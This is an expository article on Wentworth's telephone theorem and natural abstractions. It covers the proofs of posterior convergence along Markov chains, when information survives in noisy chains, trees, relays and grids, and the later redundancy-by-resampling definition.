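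When any value of one layer can be followed by any value of the next, all the values belong to a single group, so f_n must be constant and a step that carries any information must lose some of it. Hayashi and Zhao also give a version of the lemma for this case, where nothing has zero probability and the shared quantity drops out. It covers any chain that adds bell-curve noise at every step, since a bell curve gives some probability to errors of every size. Information can survive in such a chain only if the losses shrink fast enough to leave some of it. Wentworth called this possibility "the big loophole".

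### The gap between the two halves

The first half of the argument shows only that the losses shrink toward zero, but the second half assumes a loss of exactly zero. A reader of *The Telephone Theorem* pointed out that Wentworth had simplified the mathematics by assuming that the information stops falling at some layer. It may instead keep falling forever, as it does in the four-word game, and the 2021 post had no precise statement or proof for that case.

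A proof has to show that any two late layers lead to similar posteriors, however far apart the layers are. It isn't enough for neighbouring layers to lead to more and more similar posteriors, because steps can shrink to zero while the total distance they cover grows without bound, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on.

Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, closed the gap as part of a long review of Wentworth's work. Chan wrote the formal proof, and Lang marked his earlier note as obsolete. Their version covers any Markov chain M_0 → M_1 → M_2 → … whose variables are either discrete or have a probability density. It states that there are functions f_1, f_2, … such that

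1. f_n(M_n) converges in probability to some random variable f_∞, and
2. P(M_0 | M_n) = P(M_0 | f_n(M_n)) for every n.

The functions are again the posteriors, so f_n(M_n) = P(M_0 | M_n). This is a random variable whose values are probability distributions, because what the nth player believes depends on what they hear. Convergence in probability means that for any positive tolerance, the chance that f_n(M_n) differs from f_∞ by more than that tolerance goes to zero as n grows.

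The second condition has already been proved, and it holds at every layer whether or not the layers conserve anything. The rest of the proof establishes the first condition.

### Lost information as a difference between posteriors

The proof needs a way to turn a small loss of information into a small difference between posteriors. The tool for this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same possibilities, it is

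D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)).

This is the average penalty, in bits, for making predictions with Q when the true distribution is P. It is zero if P and Q are the same and positive otherwise, but D(P‖Q) usually differs from D(Q‖P), so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

Take any two layers n and m, with m further out. M_0 → M_n → M_m is a Markov chain, so by the same decomposition as before, the information lost between the layers is I(M_0;M_n | M_m). Written out in full, this is the average, over everything that can happen, of

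log₂ [P(m_0 | m_n, m_m) / P(m_0 | m_m)].

The chain condition lets us simplify the numerator. Someone who knows the nearer layer learns nothing more about M_0 from the further one, so P(m_0 | m_n, m_m) is just P(m_0 | m_n). Now hold m_n and m_m fixed and average over m_0 first. The true probabilities of m_0 are P(m_0 | m_n), so this average is exactly the KL divergence between the two posteriors. Averaging over the two layers as well gives

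I(M_0;M_n) − I(M_0;M_m) = E[ D( P(M_0 | M_n) ‖ P(M_0 | M_m) ) ],

where E stands for the average over all the ways the layers could turn out. The information lost between two layers is therefore the expected KL divergence from the nearer posterior to the further one.

In the four-word game, suppose the first listener hears "fish", and so believes "fish" with 90% probability and "dish" with 10%. Nine times out of ten the second listener also hears "fish" and has a posterior of 82% and 18%. The KL divergence between the two listeners' posteriors is then 0.036 bits. One time in ten the second listener hears "dish" and has the reverse posterior, 18% and 82%, and the divergence is 1.786 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.036 + 0.1 × 1.786 = 0.211 bits, most of it from the rare mistakes. This equals the loss between the first and second whispers in the table, 1.531 − 1.320.

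An inequality named after Mark Pinsker turns KL divergence into an ordinary distance. Let d(P,Q) be the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Pinsker's inequality is d² ≤ 0.347 × D, with D in bits (the constant is half the natural logarithm of 2). The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so

(E[d])² ≤ 0.347 × ( I(M_0;M_n) − I(M_0;M_m) ).

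The first half of the argument showed that the amounts of information approach a limit, so once n is large enough, the difference on the right is as small as we like for every later m at once. From some layer on, then, all the posteriors are close to one another on average. The space of random probability distributions is complete, meaning that any sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space, so the posteriors converge. Their average distance to the limit goes to zero, so the chance of being further away than any fixed tolerance also goes to zero, which is convergence in probability.

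The inequality also gives a rough idea of how much a late observer can be missing. If the chain has at most 0.01 bits left to lose after layer n, the probability of any event involving M_0 changes by at most 6 percentage points on average between layer n and any later layer, because the square root of 0.347 × 0.01 is about 0.059. In the four-word game, about 0.008 bits are left to lose after ten whispers. The inequality then allows a change of 5.4 points, and the actual change, from 55.4% to 50%, is almost exactly that.

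Jenner and colleagues use nearly the same ingredients in their published sketch, but in a different order. They take the small loss to show that M_0 and M_n are approximately independent given M_m, then repeat the division from the exact proof with "approximately equal" in place of "equal". Dividing an approximation by a very small probability can magnify the error, so their full proof has to track the approximation error. The identity between lost information and KL divergence avoids the division.

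### Backward martingales and tail events

A shorter proof uses a much older theorem of Paul Lévy's about backward martingales. A martingale is a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given everything so far, is the current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example. A backward martingale is a sequence that has this property when read in reverse.

Posteriors along a Markov chain form a backward martingale, meaning that the posterior at one layer is the expected posterior one layer closer to the source, given the message at the outer layer. Suppose the second listener hears "fish". There is a 90% chance that the first listener also heard "fish" and gave it a probability of 90%, and a 10% chance that the first listener heard "dish" and gave "fish" a probability of 10%. The second listener's probability for "fish" is the average, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

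Lévy's downward theorem, which Roch (2012) proves in the course notes *Lecture 11*, applies to a quantity Z with a finite average size and a body of evidence that keeps shrinking. The expected value of Z given the evidence converges to its expected value given the evidence that is never removed.

To apply it, choose a possible original message x and let Z be 1 if M_0 = x and 0 otherwise, so that the expected value of Z is the probability of x. Let the evidence at stage n be layer n and the layers beyond it. This evidence shrinks as n grows, because each stage drops one layer. By the chain condition, the layers beyond n add no information about M_0 once M_n is known, so the probability of x given this evidence is P(M_0 = x | M_n). Lévy's theorem then shows that P(M_0 = x | M_n) converges as n goes to infinity.

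Roch's proof bounds how often the probability of x can swing between two levels, such as 40% and 60%, as one moves outward. By a standard inequality for martingales, the expected number of falls from above 60% to below 40% is at most (0.4 + 1) / (0.6 − 0.4) = 7, however long the chain is, so the number of falls is finite with probability 1. The same is true of every other pair of levels. A probability that never settled down would have to swing between some pair of levels forever, so the probability of x converges with probability 1.

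This proof gives a slightly stronger result than the one based on KL divergence. It shows that the posterior probability of each message converges in every run of the game, except for a set of runs with probability zero, whereas convergence in probability would allow occasional large jumps at arbitrarily distant layers. The proof also works if M_0 and M_1 share an infinite amount of information, but it doesn't bound, in bits, how far the posterior still has to move.

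It also identifies the limit. The evidence that is never removed is the chain's tail events, which an observer could still decide after ignoring any finite number of early layers. In the four-word game, "the original word had four letters" is a tail event, because any later whisper settles it. "The third whisper was 'fish'" isn't one, since nobody who hears only the later whispers can be sure of it. "Infinitely many whispers were 'fish'" is a tail event, but it adds nothing new. If the word has four letters, the first letter keeps flipping, so this happens with probability 1. Otherwise it never happens. The tail events give information only about the length, and the limiting posterior assigns 50% to each of the two words with the right length.

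The tail of a sequence of independent random variables holds no information, because every tail event has probability 0 or 1. This is Kolmogorov's zero–one law, which Roch derives from the companion theorem for growing evidence. Zhou (2023), in another set of course notes, uses it to show that the average of independent draws from the same distribution converges to the true mean. The running average is a backward martingale, so it converges, and its limit is a constant because it depends only on the tail. The layers of a Markov chain depend on one another, so their tail events can have probabilities between 0 and 1. For example, before anyone whispers, the chance that the word has four letters is one half.

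The tail can also include facts that have nothing to do with M_0. If the fifth player adds the word "please" on a whim and everyone after that repeats it faithfully, the "please" is in the tail. The limiting posterior excludes such facts because it contains only what the tail reveals about M_0.

When M_0 has finitely many possible values, the tail events also carry exactly the amount of information about M_0 that survives. I(M_0;M_n) is the entropy of M_0 minus the average entropy of the posterior, and entropy is continuous for distributions over finitely many values. So as the posteriors approach the posterior given the tail events, I(M_0;M_n) approaches the amount of information that the tail events carry about M_0. This limit is I_∞, which in the four-word game is the 1 bit for the length.

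## Which systems carry information over unlimited distance

Whether any information about M_0 survives an unlimited number of layers depends on how noisy the steps are and on how many copies each layer holds.

### Chains that repeat the same step

With a 10% error rate, the copier preserves 0.0083 bits of information after ten copies and 0.0001 after twenty. The amount approaches zero as the number of copies grows.

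Every chain that has finitely many possible values and uses the same probabilities at every step eventually enters a closed class, which is a set of values that it can't leave and within which it can get from any value to any other. The four-word game has two closed classes, one containing "fish" and "dish" and the other containing "cat" and "hat". The only information about the start that a very late observer can recover is which closed class the chain is in and, if the chain moves through that class in a fixed cycle, its phase in the cycle.

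In one example of a phase, the players pass on a number from 1 to 6, and each replaces an odd number with a random even one and an even number with a random odd one. All six numbers belong to one closed class, because any number can eventually lead to any other. But someone who hears "4" after a hundred whispers knows the original number was even. They need to know how many whispers there were, because after ninety-nine, "4" would mean the original was odd.

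A chain can also start outside every closed class. If the game had a fifth word that the first listener took for "fish" or "cat" with equal probability, the length of the word passed on would be random. With all five words equally likely at the start, 0.8 bits of information about the original word would survive.

Niesen, Fragouli and Tuninetti (2007), in *On Capacity of Line Networks*, proved a formula for the most information that such a chain can carry. It uses the table of probabilities for getting from each value to each other value in one step. The eigenvalues of this table measure how much of a pattern is left after one step, so a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.8 shrinks by a fifth each time, and one whose eigenvalue is 1 or −1 never fades. In the limit, the chain can carry the logarithm of the number of eigenvalues of absolute value one. (Complex eigenvalues, which come from longer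 cycles, count too.)

The number of bits a system can carry over unlimited distance is log₂ of the number of its eigenvalues with absolute value 1. The 10% copier has eigenvalues 1 and 0.8, so it can carry log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A copier that always flips has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so it can carry 1 bit. The four-word game has 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8, so it can also carry 1 bit. The largest absolute value below 1 among the eigenvalues determines how fast the rest of the information disappears. For the 10% copier this is 0.8, and its square gives the 64% limit on the information each new copy can keep.

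The rule does not hold if the steps change along the way or the layers grow. Information can then survive even though no step transmits it perfectly.

### Steps that keep getting better

Suppose the copier improves over time, flipping the bit at step k with probability 1/k², starting from k = 2. A second copier improves more slowly, flipping the bit with probability 1/k. It starts from k = 3 because at k = 2 it would flip the bit half the time and erase all the information in one step.

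| After step | Chance that the copy is right, flip rate 1/k² | Chance that the copy is right, flip rate 1/k |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.4% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| 100 | 61.1% | 50.01% |
| Limit | 60.8% | 50% |

The two copiers do about equally well at first, but only the faster one preserves any information over unlimited distance. If the chance that a copy is right is (1 + c)/2, then c is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a coin toss, and a step with flip rate p multiplies c by 1 − 2p. For the slower copier, the product 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 × … simplifies to 2/(n(n − 1)) after step n, which goes to zero. For the faster copier, the product approaches 0.217, which leaves 0.034 bits of information about the original.

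In general, as long as no flip rate is one half, some information survives exactly when the flip rates have a finite sum. This sum is the expected number of flips. For the copier whose flip rate falls faster, it is 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 0.645, so with probability 1 the bit eventually stops changing. For the slower copier, the sum 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + … is infinite, and with probability 1 the bit keeps flipping forever.

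Wentworth's account of the big loophole is therefore too broad. According to *The Telephone Theorem*, neighbouring layers need to agree only approximately, and information gets through "as long as that approximation improves at each step" and converges to perfect agreement. The slower copier meets this condition. Its thousandth copy agrees with the one before it 99.9% of the time, and the agreement keeps improving, but none of the information survives. The error rates must also shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. The theorem itself still holds, because the posterior converges, in this case to 50/50.

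The sum of the flip rates hardly depends on how the world is divided into layers. If ten thin layers are merged into one thick one, its flip rate is roughly the sum of their flip rates. Light from a star can be treated as reaching the eye in a single hop or as crossing a great many layers of nearly empty space, each of which loses almost nothing. The total loss is about the same either way.

### Many imperfect copies

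Wentworth uses a piece of string to illustrate a constraint that holds only in the limit. Someone cuts two new pieces to match its length and throws the original away. They repeat this with each new piece, so layer n contains 2ⁿ strings. Each cut adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.

If the person made only one new string each time, the errors would pile up. After n cuts, the length would have an error with variance nσ², which grows without limit. But the average length of a whole layer does much better. Layer n adds 2ⁿ new errors, and the average of 2ⁿ independent errors has variance σ²/2ⁿ. The total error in the average is therefore

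σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = σ²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ).

However many layers there are, the average is at least as accurate as a single copy of the original string.

Suppose the original lengths vary with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres and each cut is off by about 1 millimetre. The strings keep at least 3.33 bits about the original length forever, which is what one direct copy would keep. A single line of copies keeps 0.5 bits after 100 cuts and 0.007 bits after 10,000.

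The conserved quantity is the average, which is a sufficient statistic for the original length at every layer. But it always differs between neighbouring layers, typically by about 0.03 millimetres between layers 9 and 10 and about 0.001 millimetres between layers 19 and 20. So information still gets through even though no exact deterministic constraint holds anywhere in the system.

Wentworth suspected that every constraint that holds only in the limit works in roughly this way, by averaging many independent errors. The copier with flip rate 1/k² is a counterexample, because each layer contains a single bit and there is nothing to average. The example is contrived, however, since it requires copiers whose error rates fall toward zero.

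### Branching trees and the noise threshold

With bits instead of strings, each copy produces two more, and each new copy is wrong with probability δ. Information then survives only if δ is small enough.

Errors in a string's length are as likely to make it too long as too short, so the average length doesn't change, but bit flips pull each layer towards an even split of 0s and 1s. If 60% of the bits in one layer are 1s and the flip rate δ is 10%, about 58% will be 1s in the next. The gap from 50% shrinks from 10 points to 8, and in general it is multiplied by 1 − 2δ at each layer.

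Chance fluctuations in the share of 1s shrink too, because each layer has twice as many bits as the last. They shrink by a factor of √½, or 0.707. The lean remains visible as long as it shrinks more slowly than the fluctuations, which means that 1 − 2δ must be greater than 0.707. This is the same as

2(1 − 2δ)² > 1,

and it holds when δ is below about 14.6%. At a flip rate of 10%, the lean shrinks by 0.8 per layer and survives. At 20% it shrinks by 0.6 and drowns in the fluctuations.

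No other way of reading the layer works past this threshold. Each bit in layer n has at most (1 − 2δ)²ⁿ bits of information about the original, and there are 2ⁿ of them, so the whole layer has at most (2(1 − 2δ)²)ⁿ bits. At a flip rate of 20%, this bound is 0.72ⁿ, or 0.0014 bits after twenty layers.

This is the Kesten–Stigum threshold. With b branches instead of two, the condition is b(1 − 2δ)² > 1, so a tree with three branches tolerates a flip rate of up to about 21%. *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (2026) recounts how mathematicians proved the threshold first for regular trees and then for arbitrary infinite trees, where b becomes a kind of average branching rate. William Evans, Claire Kenyon, Yuval Peres and Leonard Schulman proved the second result in 2000.

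The threshold can be lower for messages with more possible values. Suppose the message is a word from an enormous dictionary, and each copyist copies it correctly 60% of the time and otherwise writes a random word. On a tree with two branches, 2 × 0.6² is 0.72, below the usual threshold. But if the same word turns up in both halves of the tree, it almost certainly came from the root, because two copyists would hardly ever pick the same random word. The original word reaches arbitrarily late layers in both halves with probability 1/9, so some information survives.

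*Exact reconstruction thresholds on hypertrees over a symmetric binary alphabet* (2026) says that recovery is always possible above the Kesten–Stigum threshold and sometimes possible below it, and credits Mossel with an early proof. But Mossel and Peres showed that, for an alphabet of fixed size, the number of times each letter occurs in the last layer gives no information below the threshold. Any information that survives there is in the arrangement of the letters. This is a less contrived reason to doubt that long-range constraints are always averages.

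Some researchers study an easier version in which the observer sees every copy but not the order in which they were made. In *Broadcasting on Random Trees* (2026), each new node attaches to a randomly chosen older one, and the observer guesses the original bit by majority vote. In *Broadcasting in random recursive dags*, Briend, Devroye and Lugosi (2023) let each new node take the majority of noisy bits from several older nodes. They found a flip rate above which a vote among all nodes is no better than a coin toss. The observer can always see the early copies in these models, so information can survive without passing through layer after layer.

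### Relays that correct errors

A tree preserves a bit by making each layer twice as large as the one before. Relays that correct errors before passing a message on need much smaller layers.

Suppose that each relay in a chain receives 11 noisy copies of a bit, takes the majority, and sends out 11 fresh copies. If each copy has a 10% chance of being flipped, the majority is wrong only 0.03% of the time. After 100 relays the bit is still right 97% of the time, while a chain that sends single copies would have fallen to about 50% long before that. But after 10,000 relays the bit is right only 50.1% of the time, because later relays can't detect a wrong majority and the errors accumulate.

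Niesen and colleagues proved that when the relays work on blocks of a fixed length, an ever-longer chain can in the limit carry only what the relays could send with no chance of error. This is the telephone theorem's deterministic constraint in engineering terms. If noise can flip any bit, any block can turn into any other, so the chain carries nothing in the limit, whatever the block length or code.

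Blocks that grow with the chain do work, and they can grow very slowly. In the majority scheme, going from 11 copies to 21 makes errors about 200 times rarer, so a chain many times longer needs only a few more copies. Niesen and colleagues showed that block lengths proportional to the logarithm of the number of relays are enough to reach any rate below the capacity of a single link, and that chains of bit-flipping links need blocks that grow at least this fast. *On Achievable Rates of Line Networks with Generalized Batched Network Coding* (2021) extends this approach to chains whose links differ. In these chains, capacity shrinks much as it would without the links that can send something with no chance of error.

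The same method can carry a bit over unlimited distance. If the number of copies at relay k grows as a large enough multiple of log k, the error rate there falls faster than 1/k², so the error rates over all relays have a finite sum.

Continuous signals behave similarly. If each link adds bell-curve noise and relays only pass the signal on, the information after m links falls in proportion to 1/m. According to the survey *Information Theory of Molecular Communication* (2016), relays that compare the signal with carefully chosen thresholds can slow this decline to log log m / log m. Ignoring constant factors, the two expressions are 0.000001 and about 0.19 at a million links, but both go to zero as m grows.

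### Random networks and grids

Each relay in these chains receives a whole block at once, whereas each part of a physical system interacts with only a few neighbours. *Broadcasting on Two-Dimensional Regular Grids* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2020) studies networks with this kind of local connection. A single bit starts at the top, and each node in a later layer receives noisy bits from a few nodes in the layer above and combines them by a fixed rule.

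*Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2018), an earlier paper by the same researchers, considers random wiring, where each node can take the majority of three noisy bits from randomly chosen nodes above it. Near an even split, taking the majority multiplies a small lean toward 0 or 1 by 1.5, while noise with flip rate δ multiplies it by 1 − 2δ. The lean survives if the product of these factors exceeds 1, which requires δ below 1/6, or about 16.7%. The layers then need to grow only in proportion to log k, as with the relays.

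Layers that grow much more slowly than this cannot carry information over unlimited distance. Flipping a bit with probability δ is equivalent to replacing it with a fresh coin toss with probability 2δ. Occasionally this replacement happens on every wire into a layer at once, and that layer then contains no information about the original. If the layers stay narrow enough, the probability of such a loss at layer k is at least 1/k. These probabilities sum to infinity, so one eventually happens.

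A two-dimensional grid has k + 1 nodes in layer k, which is far more than log k. Each node receives bits from the two nodes diagonally above it, or from one if it is on an edge. The grid has as many downward paths as a tree that splits in two at every node, so the same counting argument rules out survival when the flip probability exceeds 14.6%. Below that rate, a tree would preserve the bit, but Makur and colleagues conjecture that the grid loses it at any noise level, whatever rule the nodes share.

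They proved this for two rules. When every node computes AND (1 only if both inputs are 1), they compare two grids with identical noise, one starting from 0 and the other from 1. At some layer the two grids become the same everywhere, and after that no observer can tell which bit they started from. When every node computes XOR (1 only if the inputs differ), every bit in a layer is a sum of the original bit and some of the noise, so recovering the original bit becomes a problem of decoding an error-correcting code.

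Of the 16 possible rules for two inputs, most are trivial or equivalent to others, and only four need a proof. For NAND, the opposite of AND, Makur and colleagues showed that the bit disappears if a certain mathematical function exists. They found such a function numerically at every noise level they tried, from 0.01% upwards, which is strong evidence but not a proof. They left the fourth rule, logical implication, for later.

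With random wiring and the same NAND rule, a bit survives if the flip probability is below about 8.9%. So the layout matters as well as the number of nodes. In the grid, each layer is a row. Suppose noise has created a long island of wrong bits in a row that is otherwise mostly right. A node at the edge of the island receives right bits from one side and wrong bits from the other, and its inputs don't show which side is the island. A random network has no islands, because neighbours in one layer have no neighbours in common in the next.

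A three-dimensional grid should do better, because each layer is a flat sheet, where an island of wrong bits has corners. Under a rule invented by Andrei Toom, each cell takes the majority value of itself and its neighbours to the north and east, which shrinks these islands from their corners. Makur and colleagues therefore conjecture that a three-dimensional grid can preserve a bit if the noise is low enough. Physical space is more like a grid than a tree, since the number of places at a given distance grows as a power of the distance rather than doubling at every step. If the conjectures are right, a row of simple noisy cells eventually loses all its information, but a sheet of them can retain some when the noise is low.

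### The box of gas

The main physical example in *The Telephone Theorem* is a sealed box of gas. Its layers are snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments, so "distance" here means time. As with the bouncing balls, Wentworth expected only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume to survive the chaos. Temperature, density and pressure would do equally well. If physicists found another deterministic constraint, he would add it to the list. For example, the walls of a perfectly round, smooth container can push molecules only towards the centre, so they can't change the gas's total angular momentum around it.

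However, the theorem applied literally to these snapshots implies that all the information survives. In classical mechanics, two different states never evolve into the same state, so anyone with an exact snapshot could in principle run the laws of motion backwards and recover any earlier one. Running them backwards from time n is a function f_n with f_n(M_n) = M_0, which is an exact deterministic constraint that conserves all the information in M_0. Chaos makes this calculation infeasible in practice, but it doesn't destroy any information.

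In their interview, Filan pointed out to Wentworth that different states also always stay different in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Wentworth agreed that many chaotic systems have this property. He said the information is lost in measurement, because many different states of the system lead to the same observations. The observer's instruments have limited precision, and each collision between billiard balls roughly doubles any error in the balls' direction. At that rate, an error of a nanometre grows to a metre in about thirty collisions.

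Filan then asked why chaos doesn't help the observer. If tiny initial differences have large effects later, the later state of the balls is in a sense a very precise measurement of their initial state. Wentworth replied that it measures only some very particular things about the initial state. For example, suppose a system's state is a long string of binary digits that shifts forward one place at each step, and the digits that move off the front go somewhere nobody looks. An observer can read only the first ten digits. After 100 steps, they are reading what were originally digits 101 to 110. This gives them ten bits of information about the exact initial state, but none about the ten digits they could have read at the start.

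One way to get the loss that Wentworth wanted is to replace exact snapshots with rough readings, but rough readings don't usually form a Markov chain. For example, a gas that has just spread out from one corner of a box can look identical, to any practical instrument, to a gas that has filled the box for years. If someone could reverse every molecule's velocity exactly, the first gas would return to its corner and the second would not. The exact positions and velocities carry information from the past to the future that the rough readings miss, so the theorem doesn't apply to the readings alone.

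The other way is to let in noise from outside. Molecules in the walls jostle the gas in ways that can't be read from any snapshot of it, and chaos amplifies these disturbances until they outweigh the details. If the walls have no memory, the snapshots then form a Markov chain, and information really is lost. But walls that jostle the molecules generally exchange energy with them too. For information about the energy to survive in the limit, the noise would have to scramble everything else while leaving the total energy exactly unchanged. A real box slowly leaks heat, so information about its initial energy lasts a long time but not forever.

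### Asking again

Counting the speaker's memory as part of the layer answers the objection that people can ask for lost information again. The reader who raised this objection also suggested a weaker condition, that the information must be recoverable even if some layers don't carry it. This would require either error correction or rerunning the process that produced the information.

In the four-word game, a listener can learn more by asking again without violating the data processing inequality. One whisper gives the listener 0.531 bits about the first letter of the speaker's word, and hearing it twice more, with independent errors, raises this to 0.862 bits. But between the first whisper and the second, the layer includes the speaker's memory as well as the listener's. The speaker still has the whole bit, so the information in the layer as a whole never rises.

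The same is true when the original process runs again. A mathematician who forgets a proof can work it out again because the axioms are still available, so the axioms are part of the layer. If nothing that led to the first result were left, a second attempt would be independent of the first and give no information about it.

Communication engineers use the same idea in protocols where a receiver asks for lost data again. *On the Information Velocity over a Tandem of Erasure Channels* (Chen and Wang, 2026) studies long chains of links that sometimes lose a bit but never flip it. In the simplest scheme, the source keeps sending its bit, and every relay keeps passing on the last bit it received. If a link loses the bit, the relay before it still has the bit in memory and sends it again. When each link loses half of what it carries, a bit takes about 2,000 time steps on average to cross 1,000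 links. If the receiver waits slightly longer than the average, the chance of failure approaches zero as the chain gets longer.

Chen and Wang showed that longer messages can travel at the same speed without any requests, as long as their length grows more slowly than the square root of the number of links. The source repeats each bit long enough that it doesn't run into the next one. Even relays that knew which transmissions had failed throughout the chain couldn't deliver such messages any faster.

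Links that flip bits are harder, since a relay can't detect the flips. Sridhar Rajagopalan and Leonard Schulman showed in the 1990s that a message can still cross a chain of such links at a constant speed. Nobody knows the maximum speed, even for one bit. According to *Information Velocity of Cascaded Gaussian Channels with Feedback* (2023), nerve fibres relay impulses in a similar way, through gaps in their insulation.

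Including memories keeps the theorem true but makes it harder to use. To find out what can survive, someone has to identify every memory, archive and piece of evidence that anybody might consult later, as well as the messages people pass to one another. Memories also wear out. If each stored bit has some fixed chance of flipping between one check and the next, a store of fixed size is like the relays with blocks of fixed length. It can hold information for an extremely long time, but in the limit it loses everything.

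## 2021 to 2022: what was built on the theorem, and the step to redundant information

In September 2021, soon after the telephone theorem, Wentworth published a project update that included few of these complications. He claimed that over long distances all information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost, and that people can find out what survives by solving equations, without the enormous calculations that the 2020 definition required.

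He had nearly abandoned the theorem. While thinking about chaos, he had worked out the condition for a step to conserve information perfectly. He dropped it because it seemed to cover only deterministic relationships, and he wanted results about probabilities. Two and a half months later, while looking at a drawing of nested Markov blankets, he realised that late steps must come close to meeting that condition.

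The update is too strict in describing the surviving quantities as exactly equal between two parts of a system, since the average length of his strings survives even though it changes a little at every layer. With that correction, "kept or lost" is a fair description of the limit, but the claim about equations needs more care.

### Equations instead of integrals

The 2020 definition requires averaging over all the variables in between. If they are continuous, this takes an integral with one dimension per variable. In general this problem is #P-complete, roughly as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle when finding even one can be very hard.

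A deterministic constraint involves only two neighbouring layers. To find one, a researcher looks for functions f_n and f_{n+1} whose values always equal each other. Wentworth said this isn't easy in general, but he expected it to be much easier than computing the integrals. The functions also usually take up far less space than a full probability distribution.

Suppose each layer consists of 30 bits, and the number of 1s in a layer is odd exactly when the number in the next layer is odd. Everything else about the bits is noise. A table of posteriors for one layer needs an entry for each of its 1,073,741,824 possible states, while the constraint can be stated in one sentence. Finding the constraint would also be quick if the researcher considered only whether the number of 1s among some of the bits in each layer is odd or even. A few thousand simulated pairs of layers would give ordinary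 linear algebra enough data to find every odd-or-even count that always matches between layers.

But this search is quick because the researcher has already guessed the form of the answer, and the theorem doesn't give that form. The functions in its proof are the posteriors P(M_0 | M_n), and calculating those normally requires the integrals that Wentworth wanted to avoid. Simpler functions may exist, but nothing guarantees it. If a search finds no constraint, it may have tried the wrong kind of function.

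A search can also find constraints unrelated to M_0, such as the "please" that a player added to the message on a whim. A researcher can test for this by simulating the whole chain many times and comparing M_0 with the value of the constraint at a late layer. This test requires no integrals, but it only works if the chain can be simulated and the constraint has few possible values.

Searches based on samples also accept functions that almost always agree. For example, the late copies from the slower of the two improving copiers could easily pass as a constraint, yet that chain carries no information in the limit.

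Wentworth's evidence that the approach works came from statistical mechanics, where physicists use conserved quantities for information that travels through time. That method goes back to Josiah Willard Gibbs, and the theorem extends it to other directions. But physicists didn't have to search for energy, since they could derive its conservation from the laws of motion.

Jenner and colleagues thought the theorem was much narrower than Wentworth's account suggested. The theorem makes it easier to test a constraint that somebody has already guessed, but it includes no method for finding all the constraints, and the search has to start again for every way of drawing the layers. Wentworth listed this as an open problem. There are a huge number of possible sequences of nested blankets, and each can have its own summary, as in the example of the house whose two antennas broadcast different things.

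### Information that appears in many places

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth removed the layers from the definition. He began by observing that people can learn about a good abstraction in many places and apply what they learn in many others. For example, someone can learn what pencils are made of from almost any pencil, and the answer will hold for most others.

His main example is a gear spinning in a gearbox. Anyone could work out how fast it turns from any small patch of the metal by averaging the velocities of the atoms there and allowing for the patch's distance from the axle. They could then use that speed to predict the average motion of every other patch.

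Wentworth's patches are a few nanometres across and contain about a hundred atoms each, which is too few to give the gear's speed. At room temperature, the atoms in a steel gear jiggle at around 200 metres per second in any given direction, so the average velocity of a hundred atoms is off by about 20 metres per second. The rim of a gear with a 5-centimetre radius moves at only about 5 metres per second at 1,000 revolutions per minute. A patch about 60 nanometres across, with some 16 million atoms, would give the speed to within about 1%. Even a small gear contains a vast number of patches that size, so the example still works.

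### Resampling

To make this idea of redundancy precise, Wentworth imagined forgetting one part of a system at a time and filling it in again from the others. The procedure needs a list of variables X_1, …, X_N and their joint probability distribution.

1. Draw a value for every variable from the joint distribution. Call this complete state X⁰.
2. Pick one variable at random and forget its value.
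3. Draw a new value for it from its distribution given the current values of all the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a great many times. Call the final state X^∞.

The redundant information is whatever X^∞ still reveals about X⁰, and its amount is I(X⁰; X^∞).

In the gear, step 2 means forgetting the motion of all the atoms in one patch. The gear's rotation speed can still be inferred from the other patches, so the new velocities have the right average. The jiggling of the individual atoms is new, except for whatever can be inferred about the old jiggling from the neighbouring patches. After many rounds that information is lost too, and only the rotation speed remains.

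Wentworth also applied the procedure to the genomes of many people. Where everybody has the same sequence, the redrawn genome has it too. Where 10% of the other genomes carry a mutation, the redrawn genome gets it with about 10% probability. With enough genomes, the information that remains includes how common each mutation is, but not who carries it.

The smallest example has two variables, a coin toss and a written record of it. If the record is always right, repeatedly redrawing the coin from the record and then the record from the coin preserves the result forever. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, the same process works like the 10% copier and soon erases the result.

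Resampling is always a game of telephone of this kind, with steps in time, because the successive states form a Markov chain. Statisticians call the procedure Gibbs sampling and use it to draw random samples from complicated distributions. They want the influence of the starting state to fade quickly, whereas Wentworth was interested in the information about that state that lasts longest.

### One summary for every direction

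Let F be a summary of the starting state that keeps everything relevant to where the process ends up, so that

P(X^∞ | X⁰) = P(X^∞ | F(X⁰)).

Wentworth argued that F contains the telephone summary for every sequence of nested Markov blankets, provided no two blankets in a sequence share a variable.

If the late layers of any such sequence share a quantity, with f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) and so on outward, then redrawing one variable cannot change that quantity. The variable belongs to at most one layer, say M_n, so M_{n+1} is unchanged and still gives the old value. The variable's new value is drawn from its distribution given everything else, which assigns zero probability to any value that would break the equality, so M_n also still gives the old value. The shared quantity therefore stays the same over any number of steps. F keeps everything that the process never changes, so the shared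 quantity must be a function of F.

Without the ban on overlapping layers, information could be conserved without being redundant. Suppose the graph has a single arrow from the light leaving a star to an eye on Earth. Every cut between the star and the eye crosses that arrow, so all those layers contain the same variable, and its value is perfectly conserved from layer to layer. But there is only one copy of it, so redrawing it once loses any detail that no other variable records.

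The procedure uses only the joint distribution, so nobody has to choose an outward direction. In the house with two antennas, many pockets of air along one beam carry the episode of *The Simpsons*, and many along the other carry the heart rates. Resampling any one pocket given the others preserves both. F therefore includes the summary for layers drawn along either beam, and for any other set of layers. F still depends on how the world is divided into variables.

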